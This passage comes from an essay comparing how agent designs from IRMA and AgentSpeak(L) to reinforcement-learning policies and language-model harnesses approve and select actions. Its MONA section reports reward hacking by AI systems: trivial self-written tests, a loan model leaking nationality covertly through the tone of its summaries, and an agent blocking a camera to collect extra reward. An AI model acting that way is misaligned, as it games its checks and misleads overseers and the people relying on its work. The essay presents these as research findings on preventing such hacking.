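| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would delay important work | No | Uses its own tube | Yes |

A designer can't eliminate all the bad outcomes, because Rosie saves more tubes but wastes more time if it reconsiders more readily, and misses more improvements if it reconsiders less readily.

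Bratman and colleagues also consider a perfect override, which would make the agent deliberate about a conflicting option only when this would lead to a worthwhile change of plan. They point out that such an agent might as well adopt the new option whenever the override is triggered, since deliberation would add nothing. Any conflicting option that passed the first step would then be chosen, and the separation test would fail. The two steps are distinct only because the first takes less computation and is cruder than the second.

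As it stands, the design passes the plurality test because both the library and the bookshop can pass the filter. It also passes the separation test. The agent may still select the bookshop after making a plan that rules out the library, and if the book goes on sale, the agent may switch from the library to the bookshop while both remain compatible with its plans. The design passes the order test because the agent deliberates about an option the filter blocks only if the override readmits it.

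But the filter tests only whether an option is compatible with the agent's plans. If an agent has a free afternoon, walking ten miles to a bookshop passes the filter, even if the agent would never be willing to walk that far. Even the compatibility test may be inaccurate. The filter has to be fast, so Bratman and colleagues allow for "leaky" filters, which let some incompatible options through, and "clogged" ones, which block some compatible options.

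Failing the filter isn't disapproval either. Turning up the contrast is incompatible with Rosie's plan to replace the tube, yet Rosie rightly does it. If passing the filter counted as consent, Rosie would have chosen something without consenting to it, which Aquinas thought impossible. If Rosie accepts the new option at all, it must do so during deliberation, and the design doesn't specify a separate step for acceptance there.

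### Relevant plans, applicable plans and a selection function

IRMA is an early example of a belief-desire-intention architecture, which represents an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. AgentSpeak(L), which Anand Rao designed in the 1990s, is a language for programming agents of this kind. An AgentSpeak(L) program consists mainly of beliefs and plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a context (conditions that must hold according to the agent's beliefs) and a body that lists what to do.

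When an event occurs, the agent first finds the relevant plans, which are those with a matching trigger. It then checks their contexts and keeps the plans whose contexts hold, which are the applicable plans. A selection function takes one of these. Here is how the parcel problem might look, with 90 minutes and £15 available:

| Plan | Trigger | Context | Relevant? | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
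| Call a taxi | A parcel needs delivering | 30 minutes and £12 are available | Yes | Yes |
| Book a bicycle courier | A parcel needs delivering | 50 minutes and £6 are available | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a van | A parcel needs delivering | 60 minutes and £14 are available | Yes | Yes |
| Use the post | A parcel needs delivering | 24 hours and £3 are available | Yes | No |
| Thank the sender | A parcel has arrived | The sender's address is known | No | Not checked |

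The language leaves the selection function to the programmer. The agent books the courier if the function selects the cheapest plan, and calls a taxi if it selects the fastest.

This program passes all three tests. Three plans are applicable at once. A stricter context for the van plan would make it inapplicable, but the booking would stay the same. A different selection function would change the booking even though the same three plans were applicable. Deleting the courier plan before the selection function ran would make the agent book something else.

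Here the applicable plans are an approved set only because the programmer wrote the deadline and the budget into the contexts. If the van plan's context were just "a van is free", the plan would be applicable even with a budget of £5, and "applicable" would mean only that the agent could carry it out. An AgentSpeak(L) interpreter handles both kinds of context in the same way.

The programmer could also remove the set of applicable plans without changing the agent's behaviour. If the selection function always takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, an efficient interpreter could check the contexts one by one and stop at the first that holds. The agent would book the same deliveries as before, but it would fail the plurality test, as would any agent that stops at the first acceptable option. So even for a hand-written agent, the test result can depend on how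 the interpreter runs the program.

### What an intention adds to a selection

An assistant could select the courier, then compare all its options again a second later and select the taxi. An intention lasts longer than that. Bratman and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans to attend a meeting. It works out how to get there, ignores options that would make it miss the meeting and assumes in its other planning that it will be there, without repeatedly reconsidering whether to go.

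Plans have to be stable, because an agent that constantly reconsidered them would have to think about every option again each time and would gain nothing from having them. But an agent forms its plans without knowing everything that will happen, so it also needs a way to drop them, which the override provides.

AgentSpeak(L) builds in this persistence. When the selection function picks a plan, the plan becomes part of an intention, and the agent carries out its steps over the following cycles without checking the context again. If the budget drops to £5 after the assistant has adopted the plan to book a courier, the assistant continues until a step fails or another part of the program makes it drop the intention. Soar, by contrast, keeps checking whether the selected operator still has support. A Soar agent that had proposed the courier on the basis of the budget would drop the courier as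 soon as the budget fell too low.

An intention also changes what the agent is willing to consider next. Before the assistant books the courier, the taxi passes its filter. Afterwards, the taxi fails because it conflicts with the assistant's plans, although it is as fast and cheap as before. An experimenter who offered the assistant a taxi then would see it refuse and might conclude that it had never approved taxis. To find the approved set by removing options, the experimenter would have to restore the agent to its state before it formed the intention.

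Some researchers doubt that agents need intentions at all. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that decision theorists and planning researchers questioned the need for beliefs, desires and intentions as three separate attitudes, while some sociologists and researchers on groups of agents doubted that three were enough. Bratman and colleagues grant that an agent with unlimited computing power may plausibly be modeled as working out the best action afresh at every moment, using only its beliefs and desires. They argue that real agents need intentions because computing takes time. This argument is weaker when an agent can recompute its options faster than its surroundings change.

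### Acting unless something objects

In the designs so far, an option needs something in its favour before the agent can select it, such as a mark of acceptability or a context that holds. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James thought that the idea of an action could be enough to produce it. He described lying in bed on a freezing morning and struggling to get up. Eventually the idea of getting up occurred to him when no other thought opposed it, and he found that he had got up without first approving the idea or deciding to act on it.

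*Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology* updates James's theory with global workspace theory, in which a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. On this account, people need conscious access only for choices that aren't routine, and unconscious processes handle the rest.

LIDA, a cognitive architecture based on global workspace theory, uses James's idea for deliberate decisions. The mechanism comes from IDA, an earlier software agent that helped the US Navy to assign sailors to new jobs. *IDA on Will* describes the point at which IDA has already evaluated several jobs and has to decide which one to offer a sailor. The work is done by codelets, which are small programs that each do one task:

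1. A proposing codelet puts forward one job, and the proposal becomes available to all the other codelets.
2. A timekeeper codelet starts a timer.
3. If another codelet objects or proposes a different job before the time is up, the first proposal doesn't go ahead unopposed.
4. If nothing opposes the proposal before the time is up, IDA offers the sailor that job.

Suppose IDA has evaluated jobs in Norfolk, San Diego and Pensacola. A codelet proposes Norfolk, and another objects that the sailor wants to live near family in California. A third proposes San Diego. Nothing opposes this before the time runs out, so IDA offers San Diego.

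In this process, approval is the absence of an objection, and it coincides with selection. San Diego becomes acceptable at the moment IDA settles on it. Norfolk has met an objection, and IDA hasn't judged Pensacola because no codelet proposed it. IDA therefore never approves more than one job at a time and fails the plurality test. The jobs' evaluations don't change this, because IDA doesn't compare them with a threshold for acceptability.

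IDA fails the separation test for the same reason. If a codelet had proposed Pensacola before San Diego and nothing had opposed it, IDA would have offered Pensacola, but Pensacola would also have been the only job it had approved. The change would have altered both the selection and the approval. IDA also fails the order test, because approval isn't complete until the time runs out, and by then IDA has already made its selection. Objections do influence what IDA does, since an objection to San Diego before the time was up would have stopped the offer.

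A small change to IDA would separate approval from selection. If it put each unopposed job on a list and went on to the next proposal, San Diego and Pensacola could both be on the list before it chose one. Approval would still mean the absence of an objection, but several jobs could be approved at once. The "no objection" theory is therefore compatible with separate steps. IDA lacks them because it acts on the first proposal that goes unopposed.

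IDA accepts a job if no codelet objects within the time limit, which is close to Aquinas's remark that the higher reason consents partly by failing to dissent. But the lack of an objection doesn't show the control over inclination that Aquinas required elsewhere. A codelet with a good objection to the San Diego job may have been too slow to raise it. In that case, IDA would have treated the same job as unacceptable if the time limit had been longer.

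## What a reinforcement-learning policy records about its options

In Soar or IRMA, a programmer writes the rules for which options are acceptable. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward it collects. The programmer supplies the list of actions and the reward, but no rule about which actions are acceptable. If the trained policy has a standard for acceptable actions, an observer would first look for it in the numbers the policy produces.

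### Scores and probabilities

A policy network that chooses from a fixed list usually gives each action a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(lₐ) / Σ exp(l_b)

Here lₐ is the score of action a, exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every action b on the list, including a.

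If the taxi, the courier and the van score 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 10 from every score, to get −8, −9 and −10, multiplies each exponential and the total by exp(−10). That factor cancels in the division and the probabilities stay the same, so they depend only on the differences between scores.

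Suppose an agent approves any option that scores above zero. An agent with the first set of scores approves the taxi and the courier, while an agent with the second set approves nothing. Both agents choose each option with the same probability, so their behavior is identical and their probabilities don't reveal which options they approve.

Training doesn't give a score of zero a meaning either. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example in which a policy scores four actions equally, takes the first and earns a reward of 1. The update changes the four scores in the proportions 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero, so the average score stays where the programmer's starting values put it. In a larger network the average can drift, but the reward doesn't move it towards any particular value, because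 the reward depends only on what the agent does.

The subtraction would not affect a cutoff on the probabilities themselves, but a courier's probability depends partly on the other couriers available, so it doesn't show whether that courier is acceptable. With a cutoff of 0.2, ten equally good couriers would all fail at 0.1 each, while three equally hopeless ones would all pass at 0.33 each.

The probabilities therefore record how the actions compare with one another, not whether any of them is good enough. This applies only to the network's output. Its earlier layers may hold more information, and researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks.

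### Doing nothing as a reference point

One reply is to add a "do nothing" action and fix its score at 0. The two sets of scores then produce very different behaviour.

| Action | First scores | Probability | Second scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 2 | 0.61 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| Courier | 1 | 0.22 | −9 | 0.0001 |
| Van | 0 | 0.08 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.9995 |

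The first agent nearly always sends the parcel and the second almost never does. An observer can recover the scores, because the natural logarithm of π(taxi)/π(do nothing) is the taxi's score. The actions that score above zero are those more probable than doing nothing.

This restores a reference point, but that point is another option. Adding 10 to all four scores, including the one for doing nothing, would again have no effect. "Approved" now means "ranked above doing nothing", an interpretation the option-removal test could not rule out either. An agent that has to send something can rank even an unacceptable option above doing nothing.

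Most policies don't have the fixed score. The strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used includes a "no operation" action, but the network learns that action's score along with the others. Even with a fixed score, training for reward can push a good action below it. If the taxi is always better than the van, training keeps lowering the van's score, which may fall below zero even though sending the van would be better than leaving the parcel on the desk.

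A low probability can also reflect a lack of experience rather than disapproval. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One action, "descend", works only at a staircase, and the agent needs it to reach deeper floors. Early in training the agent is seldom at a staircase, so it mostly learns that descending is useless. Because the same weights produce the scores in every state, the action's score falls at staircases too. Its probability there dropped from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.001, and recovered only after the agent had visited staircases often enough to learn what they were for.

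### The arbitrary zero of value estimates

Many agents also learn value estimates. The value of an action is the expected total of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One might say that an agent approves every action with a positive value.

But suppose the programmer adds a constant c to the reward at every step of a task that never ends. Every value then rises by

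c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the increase is 100. Three actions worth 30, 20 and −5 become worth 130, 120 and 95, so all three are positive. With c = −1, they become worth −70, −80 and −105, so none is positive. Neither value of c changes the gaps between the actions' values or which policy is best.

The argument holds only if the task never ends. If a task can finish, the constant changes the value of long routes more than that of short ones. Suppose an agent can deliver a parcel in two steps or in five, and either route earns a reward of 1 on arrival. Without discounting, the routes are equally good. If the agent loses 0.01 at each step, the short route is worth 0.98 and the long one 0.95. If it gains 0.01 at each step, they are worth 1.02 and 1.05, so the agent should take the long one. Designers use this effect deliberately. In one task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma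 and colleagues, 2025), the agent loses 0.01 at every step to encourage it to finish quickly.

A value of zero is also less arbitrary in a task that can end, because no rewards follow the end. If the agent can stop at any moment, a positive value means that an option is better than stopping now. Stopping is then the reference point, as doing nothing was for the scores, and the programmer moves that point by choosing the penalty for each step.

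### Designs that check actions separately

Several designs add a step that limits which actions a learned policy can take. They differ in what an action needs to get through.

| Design | An action gets through if | Where the standard comes from | Does a learned network apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | The rules allow it | The programmer | No |
| Learned mask | A classifier predicts that the rules allow it | The rules, through labelled examples | Yes |
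| Shield | It cannot force a later safety violation | A safety specification and a model of the surroundings | No |
| Permissive strategy | The strategy leaves it open | The specification | No |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | It resembles past actions | Whoever produced the data | Yes |
| AlphaZero | It is a legal move | The rules of the game | No |

An action mask marks the actions that are unavailable in the current state. Before applying the softmax formula, the program replaces their scores with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. If four actions all score 1, each has a probability of 0.25. Masking one of them raises the others to about 0.33 each and lowers the masked action's probability to almost zero. With the mask, the agent as a whole passes the plurality, separation and order tests, but its approval means only that an action is legal, and a hand-written function determines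 which actions are legal.

The mask also keeps the policy from learning the rule. Huang and Ontañón show that the training update for a masked action's score is zero, so the network learns nothing directly about an action from states in which it is unavailable. They trained agents to harvest resources under a mask that hid units the agents couldn't select or target, and then removed the mask. With the mask, the average return was 40 on all four map sizes. Without it, the average return was 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest, where agents selected an invalid unit at least 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. The agents still harvested some resources without the mask, but they had relied on it to exclude most invalid selections.

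Zabounidis and colleagues found the same thing in the probabilities. In Craftax, a policy trained with masks gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where descending was impossible. They therefore trained a small classifier for each action to predict from the network's internal features whether the action is valid. An action passes if its classifier's output exceeds 0.5. Several actions can pass at once, since five to eight of the 43 are typically valid.

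With the learned masks, the best agent achieved a return of 43.2, compared with 48.8 with the true masks. An agent trained with masks but no classifiers scored 45.6 with the true masks and −0.9 without them, though this exaggerates how little it had learned, because it had nothing trained to replace the masks. The successful classifiers were trained with more weight on mistakes that would change the policy's behaviour, and a version without this weighting reached only 21.2. So the learned approval is most accurate for actions that the policy is likely to select. It covers only whether an action is valid, and a valid action can still be a very bad choice.

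**Shields.** A mask usually checks whether an action is possible now, whereas a shield looks ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one from a safety specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", together with a rough model of what the surroundings can do. They treat the problem as a game in which the surroundings make the worst possible moves. Let W be the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever happens. The shield allows

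{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where g is the shield's current state, l is the latest observation and δ gives the next state.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The outflow may be zero, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before anyone can close it. At 93 litres, opening the valve is safe because the level can reach only 99. Above 93, the shield blocks the agent from opening it. In the middle of the range, the agent may open the valve or leave it closed, and it learns by trial and error which uses less energy.

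The shield's approved set depends on the model as well as the specification. If the engineers thought the inflow might reach 3 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 90 litres, even if the real inflow never exceeded 2. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers shields for specifications that contain parameters.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield that acts after the learner selects an action, passing the action on if it is safe and substituting a safe one if it isn't. In another version, the learner ranks actions and the shield takes the first safe one. Both versions keep the tank safe, but the learner now states its preference before the shield checks for safety, and a shield that stops at the first safe action never marks a second one as acceptable. If the learner receives the substitute's reward as though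 its own action had earned it, it may not learn to avoid unsafe actions, because its best policy can include them. The shield then has to stay in place permanently.

A permissive strategy leaves several actions open in a situation, instead of specifying one as an ordinary strategy does. The shield that lists its safe actions in advance is as permissive as the model allows, since it removes an action only if taking it could lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues had earlier started from a permissive strategy that was guaranteed to be correct, then used reinforcement learning to narrow it down to the most efficient behaviour. In that method, the approved set comes from a proof, and learning only selects from it.

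**Batch-constrained Q-learning.** *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed why learning only from stored records, without trying any actions, goes wrong. The agent's value estimates for actions missing from the records are little more than guesses, and an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will favour those whose estimates are too high. Normally, it would try such an action, get worse results than it estimated, and correct the estimate. With a simulated hopping robot, agents that learned only from records did much worse than the agent that had produced the records, even when both trained on exactly the same data.

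Their remedy uses a generative model to propose actions similar to those recorded for the current state, a second network to adjust them slightly, and a value network to pick the one with the highest estimated value. Here a learned model does decide which actions are considered, but it selects them for their resemblance to past actions. If past dispatchers often used the post and missed deadlines as a result, the model will still propose the post. It may also leave out a good action just because it didn't happen to generate it, so an action's absence doesn't mean the model rejected it.

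The game-playing program AlphaZero also proposes moves and then compares them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions and have had few visits so far. When the simulations end, it either plays the most visited move or picks a move at random in proportion to the visits. If three moves have 70, 25 and 5 visits, it always plays the move with 70 visits under the first rule, and plays it 70 per cent of the time under the second.

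Unlike logits, visit counts have a meaningful zero, because a count of zero means the search never tried the move. But a visit isn't approval, since the search may visit a move and show that it loses. The outcome estimate also has a meaningful zero, which represents a draw. A designer could define approval as "expected to do at least as well as a draw", but AlphaZero has no such cutoff, and in a lost position it still plays the move its search selects.

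Training adjusts the proposing network's move probabilities to match the results of the search that compares the moves, so the program's later proposals increasingly reflect its earlier selections.

### When approval is the thing to maximise

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that uses approval to make its decisions. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* calls the agent Arthur and its human overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate any actions in practice, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

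The proposal is an alternative to giving a machine a goal. A machine with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction, whereas Arthur would accept correction if Hugh would rate doing so highly. Christiano argues that a careless overseer would get a lackadaisical agent rather than a hostile one. The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to Hugh as well as to him. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano also worried that Arthur might pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh's ratings, which would bring back the original problem.

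In this design, approval works as a ranking. If Hugh would rate the courier 0.9, the taxi 0.7, the van 0.6 and the post 0.1, Arthur books the courier. He would also book it if the ratings were 0.09, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.01, even if Hugh regarded all four as unacceptable. Christiano suggests that in simple settings Hugh can give the best action 1 and everything else 0. The taxi then gets the same rating as the post, and Hugh's "approval" shows only which action he would select.

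The sizes of the ratings matter when Arthur is uncertain. Suppose he thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a fatal one 0 and a detour 0.995 in either case, Arthur takes the detour. Hugh's caution changes Arthur's decision, though the ratings still don't separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

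The approval is also Hugh's, and Arthur predicts it but need not share it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines the quantity to maximise as the extent to which the human operator would consider the action good on reflection. This differs from authorisation, since Hugh may never have given permission for anything. A designer could use the predictions to build a set of approved actions, for example by keeping every action with an expected rating above 0.5, and have the agent take the fastest, but that would be a different agent from Arthur.

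Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned a related idea into a training method. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a sequence of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for whatever it leads to later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent to maximise only

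r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer looks ahead so that the agent has no incentive to, and must judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

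In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. After training with MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

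The third was a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With a long enough planning horizon, the ordinary agent blocked a camera with one box so that it could earn reward for both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

These were small tasks built to tempt the agent, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it would be needed. The method doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that prints the expected answers. It also rules out brilliant plans that the overseer can't recognise. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model went on to do, the loan model again learned to pass on nationality.

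MONA adds approval to the immediate reward, so low approval alone doesn't rule out an action. An action with a reward of 0.9 and approval of 0.2 totals 1.1 and beats one with 0.3 and 0.7, which totals 1.0. Adding a constant to the approval of every action in a state leaves the best action unchanged, even in a task that ends, because the agent never adds up rewards across steps. Approval affects the policy during training, by changing the network's weights. The trained policy can act without consulting the overseer, and it contains the overseer's ratings only to the extent that they made some actions more probable than others.

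## Language-model agents that propose, evaluate and select

A trained policy contains no line of code that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. A language-model agent combines a trained network with an ordinary program that runs it, so a designer can add such a line to the program without changing the network. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, a 2023 framework, divides planning into proposing, evaluating and selecting, and shows where that line could go.

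### The decision cycle

In each cycle, the agent settles on one action that affects the outside world or its own long-term memory:

1. Proposal: the program obtains one or more candidate actions, usually by sampling them from the language model. If the agent has only a few possible actions, the program can take them all.
2. Evaluation: if there are several candidates, the program gives each one a value. This can come from hand-written rules, the probability the model assigns to the text, a learned value function or further reasoning by the model.
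3. Selection: the program takes one candidate, for instance the one with the highest value, or rejects them all and returns to proposal.
4. Execution: the program carries out the action, records any observation and starts again.

The cycle includes approval because the agent can reject every candidate. An agent can rank the taxi, the courier and the van by comparing them with each other, but to reject all three it needs a standard that each must meet, such as the £15 limit. The framework leaves that standard to the designer.

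Few agents in 2023 had all the steps. The paper classifies three well-known ones as follows:

| Agent | Proposes | Evaluates | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Yes | No | No |
| SayCan | No, its list is fixed | Yes | No separate step |
| Tree of Thoughts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ReAct's model writes its reasoning and then an action, which the program carries out. In the parcel example, the model might write that the bicycle courier is cheap and fast enough, then call the courier's booking site. The reasoning may also mention the taxi, but the program doesn't treat the reasoning as a list of options. The paper puts Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, in the same class, although it also has a long-term memory and can write new skills for itself.

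SayCan controls a kitchen robot with 551 skills, such as "find the apple" and "go to the table". It combines a language model's predictions with an estimate of each skill's feasibility. Suppose it multiplies estimated usefulness by feasibility. If "find the apple" has a usefulness of 0.6 and a feasibility of 0.5, it scores 0.30. If "go to the table" has a usefulness of 0.2 and a feasibility of 0.9, it scores 0.18, so the robot looks for the apple. If both skills were only a tenth as useful, the scores would fall to 0.03 and 0.018, but the robot would still look for the apple.

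Tree of Thoughts solves puzzles such as the game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose starting with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The first leads to a solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the second can't. The model evaluates these "thoughts", and the program can keep several of them as branches of a tree. But the thoughts are steps in reasoning, and the agent's only outward action is to submit an answer.

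### Sampling several actions and running one

A tree search must be able to return to earlier states. An agent often can't do this after deleting a file or sending an email, and saving and restoring a whole computer at every step is impractical. One alternative is to run several complete attempts on separate copies of the machine and keep the best one, but an agent working on someone's laptop has only one machine.

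Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, studied a method that makes the comparison before anything runs. It uses two language models, a generator and a selector, and repeats these steps at every turn:

1. The generator reads the task and the record so far and produces N possible next actions, each sampled independently.
2. The selector reads the same record and the N actions, without the generator's reasoning. It returns the number of one action and a rationale of one or two sentences.
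3. The program runs that action and discards the others.
4. The program adds the action and its result to the record.

The researchers tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands, with four attempts at each task. The generators were Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were stronger than the generators. The pass and error rates below are averages over the two selectors.

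| Generator | N | Attempts passed | Wrong submissions | Output tokens, relative to N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 5.6 to 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 5.2 to 5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 8.2 to 8.7 |

The gains are between 3.4 and 7.7 percentage points, slightly below the 5 to 10 per cent in the paper's abstract. Qwen3.6 improved mainly by giving fewer wrong answers. K2-Horizon gave wrong answers about as often as before, but with four candidates it ran out of room for its record in 1.1 per cent of attempts, down from 4.2 per cent.

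Selecting at random would have had no effect, because a random pick from N independent samples has the same distribution as a single sample. The improvement therefore depends on the selectors' preferences. They favoured actions that edited files or ran tests over those that only read files, and the agents finished in about 40 per cent fewer turns with four candidates and 50 per cent fewer with eight.

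Even with fewer turns, the method takes a lot of computation. The ratios in the table include only the text the models wrote, not the record that the selector reads at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues call the work more of a thought experiment than a practical approach, and suggest using the selector at only a few turns.

### What a forced choice hides

The selector's instructions say that exactly one candidate will go ahead. If it names the second candidate, that candidate may be the only acceptable one, the best of four acceptable ones, or the least bad of four poor ones. The selector could mention a reservation in its rationale, but the program would run the action anyway.

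How often this matters depends on the generator. Suppose that in some situation each sample has a probability p of being acceptable. The probability that all N samples are unacceptable is

(1 − p)^N

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.2 of being acceptable, the probability that none is acceptable is 0.41 for four candidates and 0.17 for eight. If the selector must choose one, the agent will run an unacceptable action at least that often, however good the selector is. If the selector could reject all four and ask for four more, for up to three rounds in total, the probability of finding nothing acceptable would fall to 0.8¹², or about 0.07. The designer would still have to decide what happens after the third round, because with p = 0 the agent could go on sampling forever.

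The paper's theoretical result doesn't require the selected actions to be acceptable either. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the method does at least as well as the generator alone if the actions it selects have an average advantage of zero or more over the situations the agent meets. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues as the generator would, and V(s) is the expected return if the generator chooses every action from s onward. Suppose an agent has damaged its files so badly that it has a 1 per cent chance of finishing. An action that raises this to 2 per cent has a positive advantage, even if the agent ought to stop and ask for help.

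A stronger selector can't make up for a poor set of candidates. Qwen3.6 passed 55.2 per cent of attempts with strong selectors, which could choose only from what it had written. Kimi-K3 passed about 88 per cent of the benchmark's tasks by itself in public evaluations that used a different harness (the program around the model).

The researchers could instead have scored each candidate separately. This would have been closer to approval, since a program can compare each score with a cutoff. They decided against it because general-purpose models are poorly calibrated for such scores and tend to need several criteria and repeated calls. They also found that a tournament between pairs of candidates required too much computation, and it would have produced only another ranking.

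### Gates that accept or refuse

*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that can refuse to run an action. It is meant to save money on calls to the language model, which many agents make after every tool result even when the next step is obvious. When the model acts, it can also store follow-up actions. Each has a complete command, an earlier action that must finish first, and a guard, which is a condition on tool results. After writing a program, for example, the model might store "compile it" and "run the tests if it compiles".

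After each result, the harness checks every stored action d in the current situation s:

eligible(d, s) = 1 if the earlier action has finished, the guard is true and the command is complete; otherwise 0.

If no action is eligible, the harness calls the original model. If one is eligible, the harness can run it without a model call. If several are eligible, a selector chooses one or abstains, and if it abstains, the harness calls the original model.

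With a single stored action, this design approves without ranking, whereas the best-of-N selector only ranks. When several actions are eligible, the harness approves them all before it ranks them and selects one, so it passes the plurality test. It also passes the separation test, because changing one guard can remove an unselected action from the eligible set without changing the selection, and using a different selector can change the selection without changing the set.

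The guard "It compiles" confirms only that the tests can run. The harness relies on the model's earlier judgement that running them is worthwhile, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge may be mistaken. Approval is therefore split between the model, which stored the action and its condition in advance, and the harness, which applies the condition later.

On 98 programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, the Codex harness passed 90.8 per cent both with and without the gate, but its tokens per task fell from 66,720 to 47,020 with it. With the gate, DeepSeek's harness improved from 71.4 to 85.7 per cent and used 88 per cent fewer tokens. On the MBPP benchmark, Codex did slightly worse with the gate, falling from 91.8 to 90.7 per cent. Most of the saving on HumanEval probably came from other changes to the harness, such as how much context it kept, since stored actions replaced only 147 of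 the 539 model calls that DeepSeek's harness avoided. In a separate MBPP experiment that isolated the effect of skipping calls, the saving was about 20 per cent.

*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, in which a trained model judges one proposed action before it runs. The model labels the action "critical" if it closes a key gap, "exploratory" if it usefully reduces uncertainty, and "noisy" if it is repetitive, irrelevant or heading in the wrong direction. The program runs critical and exploratory actions unchanged. If the action is noisy, the same model writes new reasoning and a new action, which the program runs without a second judgement.

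The judge's labelling is close to a pure approval step, since each label depends on a single action and two of the three labels let the action proceed. The judge is also often wrong. On 3,000 test decisions, its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 70.5 per cent. F1 combines the share of actions given a label that deserve it with the share of actions deserving the label that receive it. The best general-purpose model scored 59.9 per cent.

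Sun and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives, including sampling three actions at each turn and running the one a verifier preferred. Averaged over six benchmarks, their method beat the best alternative by 6.7, 5.2 and 3.2 points with small, medium and larger agents, respectively. This result doesn't show that approving beats ranking, because they trained their judge for the job on about 52 billion tokens, while the verifier was a general-purpose model. The judge also wrote replacement actions itself, and it was built on a larger model than two of the three agents.

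Sun and colleagues also found that when the judge considered an action noisy, having the judge rewrite it worked better than asking the agent to try again. Sampling again helps if the agent was unlucky, but if its record contains a false assumption, which they think is common, every new sample starts from the same mistake. An agent that rejects all its candidates may therefore need to change something before proposing more.

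### Good candidates that go unselected

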